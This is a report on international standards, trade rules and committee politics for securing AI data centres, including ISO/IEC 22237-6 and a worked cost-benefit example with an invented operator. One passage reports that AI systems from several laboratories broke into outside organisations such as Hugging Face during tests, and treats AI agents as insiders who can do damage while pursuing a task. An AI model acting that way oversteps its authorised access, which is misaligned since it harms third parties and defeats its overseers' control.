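# Standards bodies and international forums for AI data centre security and risk management

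## What an AI data centre must protect, and what a standard can do

An AI data centre is a facility built mainly to train or run AI models on large numbers of accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the parallel arithmetic the models need. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the weeks or months of computation needed to train it. A single site can therefore hold weights that rivals and foreign governments would like to have, the data and methods used to produce them, and many thousands of chips that are hard to buy.

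International standards organisations, a US government agency, a private task force and several forums of governments have begun to write rules for protecting AI data centres. Most of what they publish is not binding when it comes out. Some of it later becomes binding on companies, but much of it never does. This depends partly on what there is to protect and partly on what kind of document a standard is.

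### From the fence to the firmware

The outermost layer is the site and its buildings: the perimeter, the server halls, and the meet-me rooms, where telecommunications companies connect their cables to the centre's network. NPSA, the British government's protective security authority, also lists ownership and geography among the weaknesses attackers look for. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that operators now put training centres in remote places near power plants, and that building in countries with cheap land and energy can raise the risk.

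An AI data centre must also protect its operational technology, the systems that control power, cooling and other physical plant. The servers need these systems to keep running, and GPUs can draw much more power and give off more heat than ordinary processors. An attacker who can switch off the cooling can disrupt the servers without accessing them directly.

The servers contain the accelerators, and each component runs firmware, the low-level software beneath the operating system. Malicious code in firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. If several customers share a chip and nobody clears its memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data.

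A fast internal network connects these servers so that thousands of chips work as one machine. Ordinary security practice starts to fail here because companies usually inspect traffic where it enters or leaves the building, while the great majority of traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that the networks linking accelerators have no points at which to inspect it.

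Administrators run all this through management systems. Each server has a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, which works independently of the main operating system. Administrators can use it to restart the machine, change its settings or replace its firmware remotely. This is convenient, but it can also allow one intrusion to spread across a whole cluster.

Much of the software that runs on this hardware is open source and changes quickly. In December 2022 attackers slipped a malicious component into the supply chain of PyTorch, a framework that many AI developers use to build and train models. Staff and suppliers are involved at every layer. Only a few firms make the specialised hardware, so buyers have little leverage to demand better security. Lee gives the example of Bender, a German supplier of power equipment to data centres. In 2024 a ransomware gang got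 into Bender's systems and reached financial and banking data.

Different people look after these layers, and different documents cover them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the computing environment and leaves the site, the plant, the suppliers and the staff to companion work. Anyone assessing a claim that a data centre "meets the standard" therefore needs to know which layers that standard covers.

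### What an attacker would want

The weights are the obvious target, but an attacker may find it easier to steal a checkpoint, which is a copy of the partly trained model. Operators save checkpoints during long training runs so that a fault does not wipe out all the progress. They have to save often because hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Each checkpoint is portable, so frequent saving gives attackers more files worth stealing.

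Training data is expensive to collect and may include personal or confidential records. The algorithms, meaning the methods a laboratory has developed for training its models, take up far less storage than the weights, and an engineer can memorise some of them and take them to another employer. Chips can be resold, and governments restrict where some of them may go. The service itself is also a target, because banks, hospitals and the developer's own customers may depend on its availability.

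Unlike most theft, stealing a model's weights leaves the owner with the original, so the owner may not notice. No one can take the stolen copy back. A distillation attack doesn't require a break-in. The attacker sends a model very large numbers of queries and uses the answers to train a cheaper imitation. Physical barriers don't help against this, so the operator has to monitor who asks the model what.

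Sabotage could involve poisoned training data, an altered checkpoint or interference with the chips. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which an attack on GPU memory badly degraded a model's accuracy. They also describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns wrong results without raising an error. When a training run goes wrong, the defender may therefore be unable to tell whether the cause is sabotage or defective hardware.

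An outage is at least visible. Lee reports that a five-hour failure of network devices, with no attacker involved, cost the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) $34 million in revenue in 2021.

Misuse of compute is the least clear-cut of these harms. It means using the accelerators for work that their owner did not authorise or that a government forbids, such as training a model for a buyer who may not lawfully have the chips, or attacking other people's computers. Nothing goes missing or breaks, so safeguards against theft and outages may not detect it. Guo and Tomlinson list threats and challenges under fourteen headings, none of them for misuse of compute.

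### Criminals, states and insiders

Criminals mostly want money. They encrypt data and demand a ransom, or flood a service with traffic until it stops. Security planners assume that such attackers will give up when an attack costs more than it earns. They can't assume that of a state, which has patience, money and spies, and may want a model for reasons other than profit. How much protection is enough therefore depends on which attackers it is meant to stop. RAND, a US research institute, has built a five-level scale for protecting model weights on that principle.

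States can also attack data centres physically. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close by damaged a third in Bahrain. These were general cloud facilities, not AI data centres in the strict sense, but AI data centres have the same kind of walls and power supplies. AWS divides each region into availability zones, physically separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networks, so that the region survives the loss of any one zone. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the drones put two of the three UAE zones out of action, and that some of the damage was from water after the fire suppression systems went off.

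Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there; AWS declined to comment. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that AWS acknowledged in September that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. Spare capacity of this kind relies on sites failing independently, but an enemy who chooses the targets can make them fail together.

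Insiders already have access that outsiders must first gain. They may be employees, contractors or administrators, either malicious or careless. NPSA advises owners to treat staff as a defence as well as a risk, since an attentive workforce notices things that cameras miss. Who counts as an insider differs between developer and operator. A developer that rents space for its model in another organisation's data centre also has to worry about the operator's technicians, while the operator's concerns include the code its customers bring in.

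Guo and Tomlinson also put AI agents in this group. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. They justify including agents in one sentence, citing their autonomy, but the argument can be filled in. An agent working in a laboratory runs on the laboratory's machines, under an account with real permissions, and chooses its own next step. Perimeter controls do nothing to stop it. It can do damage without a malicious motive, by taking a bad step towards the task it was given.

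Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records that between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their systems had broken into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's and Google's each broke into three organisations.

People disagree about what these episodes prove. Some critics attribute many of them to poor security at the companies, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a similar argument in a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing, and that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge. Either way,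 a data centre operator needs tighter limits on what an agent's account can reach, and someone to review the logs. None of the incidents in the Associated Press timeline involved an agent stealing its developer's weights, so they are better evidence for misuse of compute, in which a laboratory's own accelerators drive attacks on third parties, than for theft from within.

### What kind of document a standard is

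A control is a specified safeguard, such as a rule that nobody enters a server hall alone. A company can write that rule into its own security policy and delete it next month. If the company announces at a summit that it will follow the rule, the rule becomes a pledge, and breaking it will usually do some harm to the company's reputation and nothing more. If a parliament puts the rule into law, a regulator or a court can punish a company that ignores it. Two governments might agree in a treaty to apply the rule to every server hall in both countries, but the treaty would generally not bind a company until the company's own government passed a matching law.

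A standard is a document of agreed requirements or guidance, and it is voluntary unless something else makes it binding. ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, describes the organisations that write standards as voluntary and rules-based, with procedures for involving many interested parties and reaching consensus. These organisations also regularly review each standard and confirm, revise or withdraw it. The ICC represents business and wants governments to rely on market-made standards, which is a reason for some caution about its enthusiasm, though its definitions are conventional. The paper also acknowledges that standards-setting is often slow compared with the pace of AI, and that a standard cannot extend a regulation or replace a government.

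A standard improves on a good company policy because outsiders help write it, the company can't quietly change it, and, if it is well drafted, an outsider can check whether the company complies. AI developers mostly lack such a standard at present. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the conditions of AI training and concluded that they were designed for something else. Much in them remains useful, but they don't adequately cover checkpoints, and they offer no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the poisoning of a training run. Developers and operators either treat the site as an ordinary data centre or make up their own list of controls, and customers have no consistent basis for judging such a list.

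### Four routes to binding force

Suppose a standards body (an organisation that drafts and approves standards under published rules) issues a standard for AI data centres. The standard requires two-person access to server halls, a separate network for the management controllers and encryption of every checkpoint. Tarnholt, an invented company, rents out accelerators at a single large site. Its managers read the standard, estimate the cost and do nothing, which breaks no rule.

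Then a developer offers Tarnholt a three-year contract to train the developer's next model, with a clause that requires Tarnholt to follow the standard. Once Tarnholt signs, the standard binds it, but it owes that duty only to the developer. If Tarnholt leaves checkpoints unencrypted, the developer can terminate the contract or sue, but it can also overlook the breach because it needs the chips. A government that is a large buyer can impose the standard in the same way.

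More customers arrive, and each wants to send its own inspectors. Tarnholt prefers to pay an independent auditor for a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the standard's requirements, and to show everyone the resulting certificate. Certification creates no legal duty to the public, but Tarnholt has a reason to comply because it would lose business along with the certificate. A buyer should read the certificate's scope, since the auditor may have examined the building and the door records but not the management network. The date also matters because, as Guo and Tomlinson observe, conventional audits rely on snapshots, while models, data and storage in an AI data centre change all the time.

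Regulation can lead Tarnholt to follow the standard even if no customer asks for it. The country where it operates passes a law requiring data centres to take "appropriate" security measures, and the regulator names the standard as one accepted way to comply. Tarnholt may still use other measures, but it would have to persuade the regulator that they are as good, so in practice it follows the standard. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. A company that meets the officially recognised standard is treated as meeting the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity. A stricter law could make the standard compulsory.

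Finally, Tarnholt wants 20,000 new accelerators from a foreign manufacturer, whose government allows their export only under a licence that requires compliance with the standard, among other conditions. Tarnholt's own parliament had no say in this. Tarnholt can refuse the conditions and go without the chips. If it accepts and then breaks them, it may lose future shipments, which would hurt a company that rents out accelerators more than most fines. The licence does not guarantee an inspection, and without one the licensing government's officials have only Tarnholt's written assurance and perhaps a copy of last year's certificate.

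## Why organisations accept or ignore a standard

When no law, contract or licence forces a company to follow a standard, it does so either because its managers accept the standards body's right to set the rule or because they have worked out that following it benefits the company. Political scientists call that acceptance legitimacy and distinguish it from the power to enforce. Either motive can exist without the other. Managers may respect a standard but find it too expensive to follow. A company may also hold a certificate from a body it doesn't respect because a customer asked for one.

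### Input, output and throughput

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf sought to explain how the European Union could make binding decisions when its elections carried so little weight. He distinguished input legitimacy, where people accept a decision because they or someone representing them helped make it, from output legitimacy, where they accept it because it solves their problem. In a 2013 article, Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between participation and results is competent, transparent, open to outsiders and accountable. She argued that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and vice versa, but that a fair process adds little legitimacy while a biased one can undermine the other two kinds.

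For a standard on server halls, input legitimacy depends on whether operators, developers, chip makers, customers and governments had a seat on the committee, including those from countries with no large AI company. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether they saw the drafts in time and whether the committee answered their objections. Output legitimacy depends on whether a building that meets the standard prevents theft, which is hard to judge. A year without a known theft may mean that the controls worked, that nobody tried, or that somebody copied the weights unnoticed. People therefore rely on the membership and the procedure, which they can see, though neither is evidence that the controls work.

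For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European firms to find out who wins when governments leave rule-making to private international bodies. The survey covered ISO and IEC, the two large international organisations for technical standards, and the body that sets international accounting rules. To influence the rules, firms needed more than money and expertise. They also had to hear of a proposal early, while it was still easy to change, and have someone represent their view in the committee. In most European countries, a single national standards body informs firms about ISO and IEC proposals and represents them. The United States has many competing organisations, and American firms more often found out late. Consistent with this, Kerry (2024) reports in *Small yards, big tents* that representatives of EU member states hold a majority of the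 secretariat posts in ISO, IEC and their committees.

### The World Trade Organization's six principles

Trade law gives governments their own reason to care how a standards body works. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges member governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count. In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees it agreed six principles for developing international standards and reconfirmed them in 2009, according to the International Trade Centre's *International standards*.

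| Principle | What a standards body should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Give interested parties in all WTO member countries easy access to work programmes, proposals and final results, and time to comment in writing |
| Openness | Admit the relevant bodies of all WTO members without discrimination, at every stage |
| Impartiality and consensus | Favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile conflicting views |
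| Effectiveness and relevance | Answer a real regulatory or market need without distorting the market, and where possible specify performance, not design |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies |
| Development dimension | Look for practical ways to help developing countries take part |

Openness and the development dimension concern input, transparency and impartiality concern throughput, and effectiveness and coherence mostly concern output. Weiss (2016), in an article published by the American standards body ASTM, interprets the decision to mean that whether a standard is international depends on the process used to develop it, not on the name of the body. That interpretation suits American organisations such as ASTM, which would otherwise have to leave the word "international" to ISO and IEC.

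Suppose a government requires every imported server to protect its firmware in a certain way. A foreign manufacturer objects, and its government complains at the WTO that the rule is a disguised import barrier. The rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade only if it follows a relevant international standard and serves an aim named in the WTO treaty, such as national security. The complaining government then has to show otherwise.

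The duty leaves governments some freedom over which standard they choose and how they use it. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) notes that this freedom has caused friction in committee work, negotiations and disputes. The principles have still acquired some legal weight. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body relied on them in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. It declined to treat a definition from a dolphin conservation agreement as an international standard, because countries could join that agreement only by invitation. The same reasoning would count against a security standard written by a closed group of allied governments. Negotiators of regional trade agreements have also borrowed the principles. *How does the regular work of WTO influence regional trade agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and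 Wijkström, 2018) examined 260 such agreements and called the principles arguably the committee's most important decision in over twenty years.

Trade law applies unevenly to data centres. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods such as servers and cooling units, but exempts what a government specifies when it buys for its own use. Rules about running a service, such as who may enter a server hall, fall under a separate, less demanding WTO agreement.

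### Who attends

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is the best-documented AI standards committee, though it does not write rules for data centres. It works on standards for the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once the European Commission has approved the finished standards, companies that follow them will gain a presumption of conformity with those requirements, so the committee's membership has attracted attention.

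Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) has the most detailed count. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used mostly LinkedIn to identify 143 apparent members of JTC 21. It also examined the lists that a few national standards bodies publish for their AI committees, which decide how each country votes.

| AI committee | Members counted | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
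|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (Europe) | 143 | 55%, with consultancies | 16%, with think tanks | 9% |
| AFNOR (France) | not stated | more than half | 18% | 4% |
| BSI (United Kingdom) | 89 | more than half | about one in five | 2 people |
| Dutch national committee | 52 | 30 people | not stated | not stated |

More than half of the corporate members of JTC 21 worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. All four members from Chinese companies worked for Huawei. For ISO as a whole, the newest figures cited are from 2004, when industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent.

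Delegates representing different countries can work for the same company, because a multinational may join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that experts from different countries defended each other's comments when both worked for the same company. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, but their freedom in that role was limited because a head of delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed.

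These percentages may not represent the whole committee, because the campaigners found at most about seven in ten of its members and possibly fewer than half. The Commission put the committee's size at more than 200 experts in January 2025, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives more than 300. There may also be a bias in who reports membership online, although the campaigners saw no reason to expect one, because consultants can win business by advertising a seat on the committee and so have more reason than civil servants to mention it.

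A survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness gave a different result. The group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and in February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The membership may have changed, or one count may have classed self-employed consultants as "independent" and the other as consultancies. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login.

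Headcounts also leave out time and money. An officer on one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text. A participant from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. The EU funds some organisations to balance participation. According to the Commission, it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. This money covers their work on all kinds of standards, and none of the four has a vote on the committee.

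### Whether industry dominates

Corporate Europe Observatory accuses companies of writing the rules for their own products. Drafting often starts with a call for contributions, and a company with an internal policy can offer it as the first draft. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

The Commission replies that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. It also rejects the campaigners' proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. These are good reasons to include industry, but they don't justify giving it a majority, and they are irrelevant to whether the public may know who the members are. The Commission can also point to influence on the other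 side, since Small Business Standards leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

Some of the complaints come from business. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) also find that participation and influence in the committees are unbalanced, and they worry about start-ups that face significant annual compliance costs. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems. Small firms can't afford the years of meetings that large ones can, so the imbalance exists within industry as well as between industry and everyone else.

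A dispute over the word "risk" is stronger evidence than the headcounts that a committee's membership affects what its standards say. According to one expert who sat on both committees, American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as its quality management standard. The Commission ruled it unsuitable. In the ISO document, risk means risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The argument took up more than a year of JTC 21's time. The same expert said that nobody had challenged the definition at international level, where the campaigners' sources said almost all the participants were large technology companies.

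The dispute over secrecy is unresolved. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the process by citing the WTO's transparency principle and CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct. The code also tells participants not to reveal who else attended a meeting, or whom those people work for, when using information that is not in the official minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public must have access to finished standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants. She has since asked the Commission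 for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on standards. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the regulation would strengthen the duty to include small firms, civil society and academics, provide free access to standards developed under EU law, and cut the average development time from six years to four. National bodies would have to charge small firms less to take part, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to approve the proposal. Consulting more people in less time will be difficult, and the proposal relies partly on binding deadlines to achieve this.

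### When the best evidence is secret

An open committee persuades its members by showing them evidence. For a standard on fire doors, anyone can watch a door being tested in a fire. For a standard on defence against a hostile state, the evidence may be a technique that an intelligence agency found in a foreign network or uses itself, or a break-in that an AI developer has kept from its customers. The agency won't describe its technique to delegates from dozens of countries, some of which may employ the attackers. If the people with this evidence say nothing, the committee writes a standard that defends against old attacks. They could recommend a control without explaining why it is needed, but the other members would then have to trust them.

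In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised on the design of the Data Encryption Standard, and outsiders suspected it of planting a weakness. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers at IBM, disclosed that the team had known about a method of attack in 1974 and had strengthened the cipher against it, but had kept the method secret after talks with the NSA.

Distrust of a standard's backers can lead others to reject it. In 2006 NIST published a set of random number generators that included Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had championed. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept the means to predict its output. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. At the time,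 a committee member without a security clearance could not have told whether the NSA's advice was honest. The distrust persisted after the generator was withdrawn. In 2018 an ISO and IEC committee dropped two later NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after objections from delegations that included American allies, although nobody had published a practical attack on the full version of either cipher.

The case for secrecy is strongest for attack methods and test procedures, and weak for a standard's requirements and the names of the people who wrote them. A good cipher stays safe after publication because only the key has to be secret. A data centre has more to keep secret, since its guard rotas and camera positions protect it less once an attacker knows them, but a standard rarely needs that much detail. A requirement such as "Two people must be present when anyone opens a server" helps a thief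 very little, whereas the method for testing whether a shielded room leaks signals may help a good deal.

One compromise is a public standard with a restricted annex. Governments already do something like this for TEMPEST, the protection of equipment against eavesdropping on its stray radio emissions. They classify the detailed limits, and approved laboratories test against them. But a buyer in a country without access to the annex must accept a test result it cannot check, and a restricted annex would be hard to reconcile with the WTO's transparency principle.

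Another option is to let a smaller group write the rules. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups for advanced AI, using ratings based on judgement rather than measurement. A group of like-minded governments rates high for speed and expertise but low for legitimacy. A group as broad as the current ISO and IEC committee on AI gets the opposite ratings. A group that includes both the United States and China rates high for expertise and falls between the other two on speed and legitimacy.

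In its standards strategy, the US government claims a leading role on national security topics. Kerry warns that a broad reading of "national security" would erode the American commitment to standards led by industry and other interested parties, and he would limit that role to concrete needs such as defence purchasing. AI data centres are hard to place under this limit, because they are mostly commercial buildings whose contents interest foreign intelligence services.

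### The sum a firm does

Even managers who trust a standard have to decide whether to pay for it. Let *C* be the yearly cost of complying, *p* the fall in the yearly probability of a serious breach, *L* the firm's own loss if the breach happens, and *M* the yearly gain in market access, such as contracts that require a certificate. The firm complies if

*C* < *pL* + *M*.

Other people lose from a breach too. If *E* is their loss, society wants the firm to comply whenever

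*C* < *p*(*L* + *E*) + *M*.

Between the two lies a range of standards that society would want and the firm will refuse.

In another example, the standard would cost the invented company Tarnholt $12 million a year. Compliance would cut the yearly chance that someone steals a customer's model weights from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, so *p* is 0.02. A theft would cost Tarnholt $150 million, mainly in cancelled contracts, and the certificate would bring in $4 million a year. The yearly benefit is 0.02 × $150 million + $4 million = $7 million, which is less than the $12 million cost, so Tarnholt declines to adopt the standard.

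A theft also causes $900 million of losses to others, because the developer loses its lead over its rivals and strangers suffer from whatever the thief does with the model. Including these losses, the benefit to everyone is 0.02 × $1,050 million + $4 million = $25 million, about twice the cost. Society gains nothing from *M* if a competitor loses the contract that Tarnholt wins, but the benefit without *M* is still $21 million.

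Tarnholt is $5 million short, but several things could close the gap without changing the standard. A large customer could make compliance a condition of contracts worth a little over $5 million a year to Tarnholt, which would raise *M*. A government that controls access to chips could do the same with export licences. A court could make Tarnholt liable for a little over $250 million of other people's losses, which would move that amount from *E* to *L*. A subsidy would lower *C*.

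The answer depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows well. If the standard cut the risk by half a percentage point instead of two, the benefit to everyone would be about $9 million even with *M* included, and society should decline it too. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty because the people with the best evidence about *p* often can't publish it. Managers who trust the standards body may accept its word that the controls work, but those who don't will assume a low *p* and refuse. The body's standing also affects *M*, because a certificate opens more markets if more buyers and governments accept it.

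The cost of adopting a standard varies from firm to firm. Much of it is fixed, so a small operator pays a larger share of its income than a large one. ICC says that many organisations struggle to adopt AI standards because they lack awareness, technical expertise or clarity about the law, and that duplicate standards and compliance schemes raise the cost of doing business. An operator that must meet three overlapping standards may pay to have the same security control audited three times.

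Publishing a standard does not make it a success. Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, counted 120 published ITU standards on AI and another 130 under development in March 2025 (*Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*). Kerry's main test of a standard's quality is tougher: adoption in the marketplace. That test works well for plugs and file formats, where the people who choose the standard also bear most of the consequences, but badly when *E* is large. Tarnholt turned down a standard that was worth nearly twice its cost even without *M*, yet it would readily accept a lax one that cost $1 million, stopped no thefts and brought in the same $4 million of business.

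## ISO and IEC standards for buildings and security management

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish three standards that are relevant to AI data centres. ISO/IEC 22237 covers the building and its plant, ISO/IEC 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how it manages AI. An operator can meet all three and still leave its model checkpoints vulnerable to a determined thief, because each standard lets the operator decide how much risk to accept.

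### How a draft becomes an international standard

ISO and IEC each have one member per country. Companies can't join or vote, but they send experts through their national member, which casts the country's vote. A joint committee, JTC 1, handles information technology and divides the work among subcommittees. SC 27 wrote ISO/IEC 27001, SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001 and SC 39 wrote ISO/IEC 22237. A country joins a subcommittee either as a participating member, which must vote, or as an observer. SC 39 has 25 participating members and 15 observers, according to its *SC 39 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

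A new standard starts as a proposal. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and in a subcommittee as large as SC 39 at least five of them must promise to send experts. A working group writes a draft, which the subcommittee revises until no important party still has a substantive objection. All national members may then vote on the draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, excluding abstentions. If the text needs further technical changes, a final ballot follows with the same thresholds.

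A draft standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, even if two-thirds of the participating members approve it. Suppose 24 participating members vote on a draft from SC 39 and 16 approve it, which is exactly two-thirds. Six other countries also vote yes. The draft has 22 of the 30 votes, but it fails because the eight votes against are nearly 27 per cent of the total. The United States has more AI data centres than any other country, but it has one vote, the same as Luxembourg, so it cannot pass or block a draft alone.

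JTC 1 also issues documents that are weaker than international standards. A technical specification needs only a two-thirds majority of participating members. A technical report needs a simple majority and contains information but no requirements, so nobody can certify a site against it.

ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 39 Sustainability, IT & Data Centres* (2025) traces SC 39 to a study group on the energy efficiency of data centres. JTC 1 set up the subcommittee in 2011 to work on resource efficiency in IT, with the United States running its secretariat. Most of its published standards are still ways of measuring how well a data centre uses power, water and equipment. Its series on buildings includes one part on physical security.

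### The steps in ISO/IEC 22237-6

In February 2024, ISO/IEC (2024) issued ISO/IEC 22237-6 as a full international standard, replacing a technical specification from 2018. To conform, an operator must assign a Protection Class to every space based on a risk analysis, apply the requirements for each class, and use access and alarm systems that meet the standard's technical rules.

In the risk analysis, the operator values its assets, and may have to raise the value where data accumulates. It estimates how likely an attack is, and considers both forcible threats, such as a gang with cutting tools, and surreptitious ones, where the attacker wants to stay undetected. It also looks for weaknesses in the building and in the technical controls on the data. These four inputs give a baseline risk, which the operator reduces with physical, technical or procedural measures.

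The four Protection Classes set out who may enter an area. Class 1 areas are public or semi-public, and Class 2 areas are open to all authorised staff and visitors. Class 3 areas admit only specified staff and visitors, and Class 4 areas admit only specified staff with an identified need to be there. Anyone else needs an escort. The draft behind SIST (2021), the Slovenian edition of the matching European standard, arranges the classes as four layers of protection. In that draft, separate areas of the same class are "islands" with connections between them.

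A Protection Class applies to a space or a cable route. CENELEC's *prEN 50600-1* (2026), a draft revision of the European series, does not allow a single Protection Class for a whole data centre. If an operator advertises a "Protection Class 4 data centre", that label is not part of the European series.

The operator assigns classes separately for each kind of hazard:

- Unauthorised access, where the requirements extend to roofs, parking, visitors, cable routes and the cabinets that hold the servers.
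- Intrusion, meaning the detection of people who break in and the barriers that slow them down.
- Fires that start inside, with rules on fire compartments, detectors and extinguishing systems.
- Other internal events, such as water leaks or a cooling failure.
- External events, such as floods, earthquakes, lightning and explosions. Here the standard sets out measures for Classes 1 to 3 only.

Some risk always remains, and the standard requires the operator to decide what to do about it, guided by how much risk the asset owner will accept. The operator can tolerate the risk and do nothing more, treat it with extra measures, transfer it to someone else (usually an insurer), or terminate the activity that causes it.

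### Tarnholt's yard, plant room and accelerator hall

Tarnholt, the invented company that rents out accelerators, might start with the customer's model. During training, each server in the accelerator hall holds a fragment of the weights, while the checkpoint store in the same hall holds complete copies. The store is therefore worth far more to a thief than any single server, so Tarnholt raises its value in the analysis. Tarnholt then assigns these classes:

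| Space | Access | Intrusion | Fire | Other internal events | External events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard inside the perimeter fence | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plant room for power and cooling | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accelerator hall | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Tarnholt chose these classes itself, subject to any minimum that the series sets for a type of space. Delivery drivers and booked visitors cross the yard, so Class 2 is enough there. Only technicians with work to do may enter the hall. The plant room is harder to classify. Outside contractors service the chillers and batteries, which is a reason for Class 3, but anyone who shuts down the cooling also stops the hall. Tarnholt could put the cooling controls in a separate, locked Class 4 room and leave the rest of the plant at Class 3.

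CENELEC's draft recommends that the total delay from all barriers exceed the time needed to stop an intruder. Suppose the fence holds for one minute, the outer wall for four and the hall door for six, and guards arrive eight minutes after an alarm. The total delay is 11 minutes, but if the first sensor is on the inside of the outer wall, the alarm sounds only after five minutes. The door holds for another six, so the intruders reach the servers two minutes before the guards. Moving the sensor to the fence solves the problem without strengthening any barrier. These measures do not stop a technician with a valid pass or an attacker who arrives over the network.

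Tarnholt deals with its remaining risks in four ways. It treats the risk of a technician copying a checkpoint by requiring a second person in the hall and blocking the storage ports. It insures the chips against theft, but insurance is less useful for the weights because a payment does not get the model back or compensate strangers harmed by whoever has it. It tolerates the risk of a drone strike because it can't afford to put the hall underground. If a developer asks it to host a model that a foreign intelligence service would badly want, it can terminate that risk by refusing the job.

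Another operator with the same building could tolerate all of these risks and also conform, if it applied the requirements of its chosen classes. The owner decides whether the analysis counts losses to outsiders, so a conforming site can still have too little protection from outsiders' point of view.

### Downtime, theft and equipment

The series does not cover the choice or configuration of IT equipment, network equipment or software. It therefore excludes accelerators, their firmware, management controllers and the internal network, so a site could conform even if every management controller still had its factory password. It also excludes safety and electromagnetic compatibility (whether equipment disturbs other equipment), because other standards and regulations cover them.

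A less obvious limitation comes from the emphasis on keeping services running. CENELEC's draft defines an event's risk by its impact and probability, and focuses on events that interrupt the service. Its example scale of impact runs from the loss of a non-critical function to the loss of a critical function or of life. Copying a model's weights doesn't interrupt the service, so it has no obvious place on that scale. Operators can still include theft, because the draft lets them measure impact by cost or other consequences, and the security part begins with the value of the data. But an operator who uses only the example scale can fill it in correctly and miss theft.

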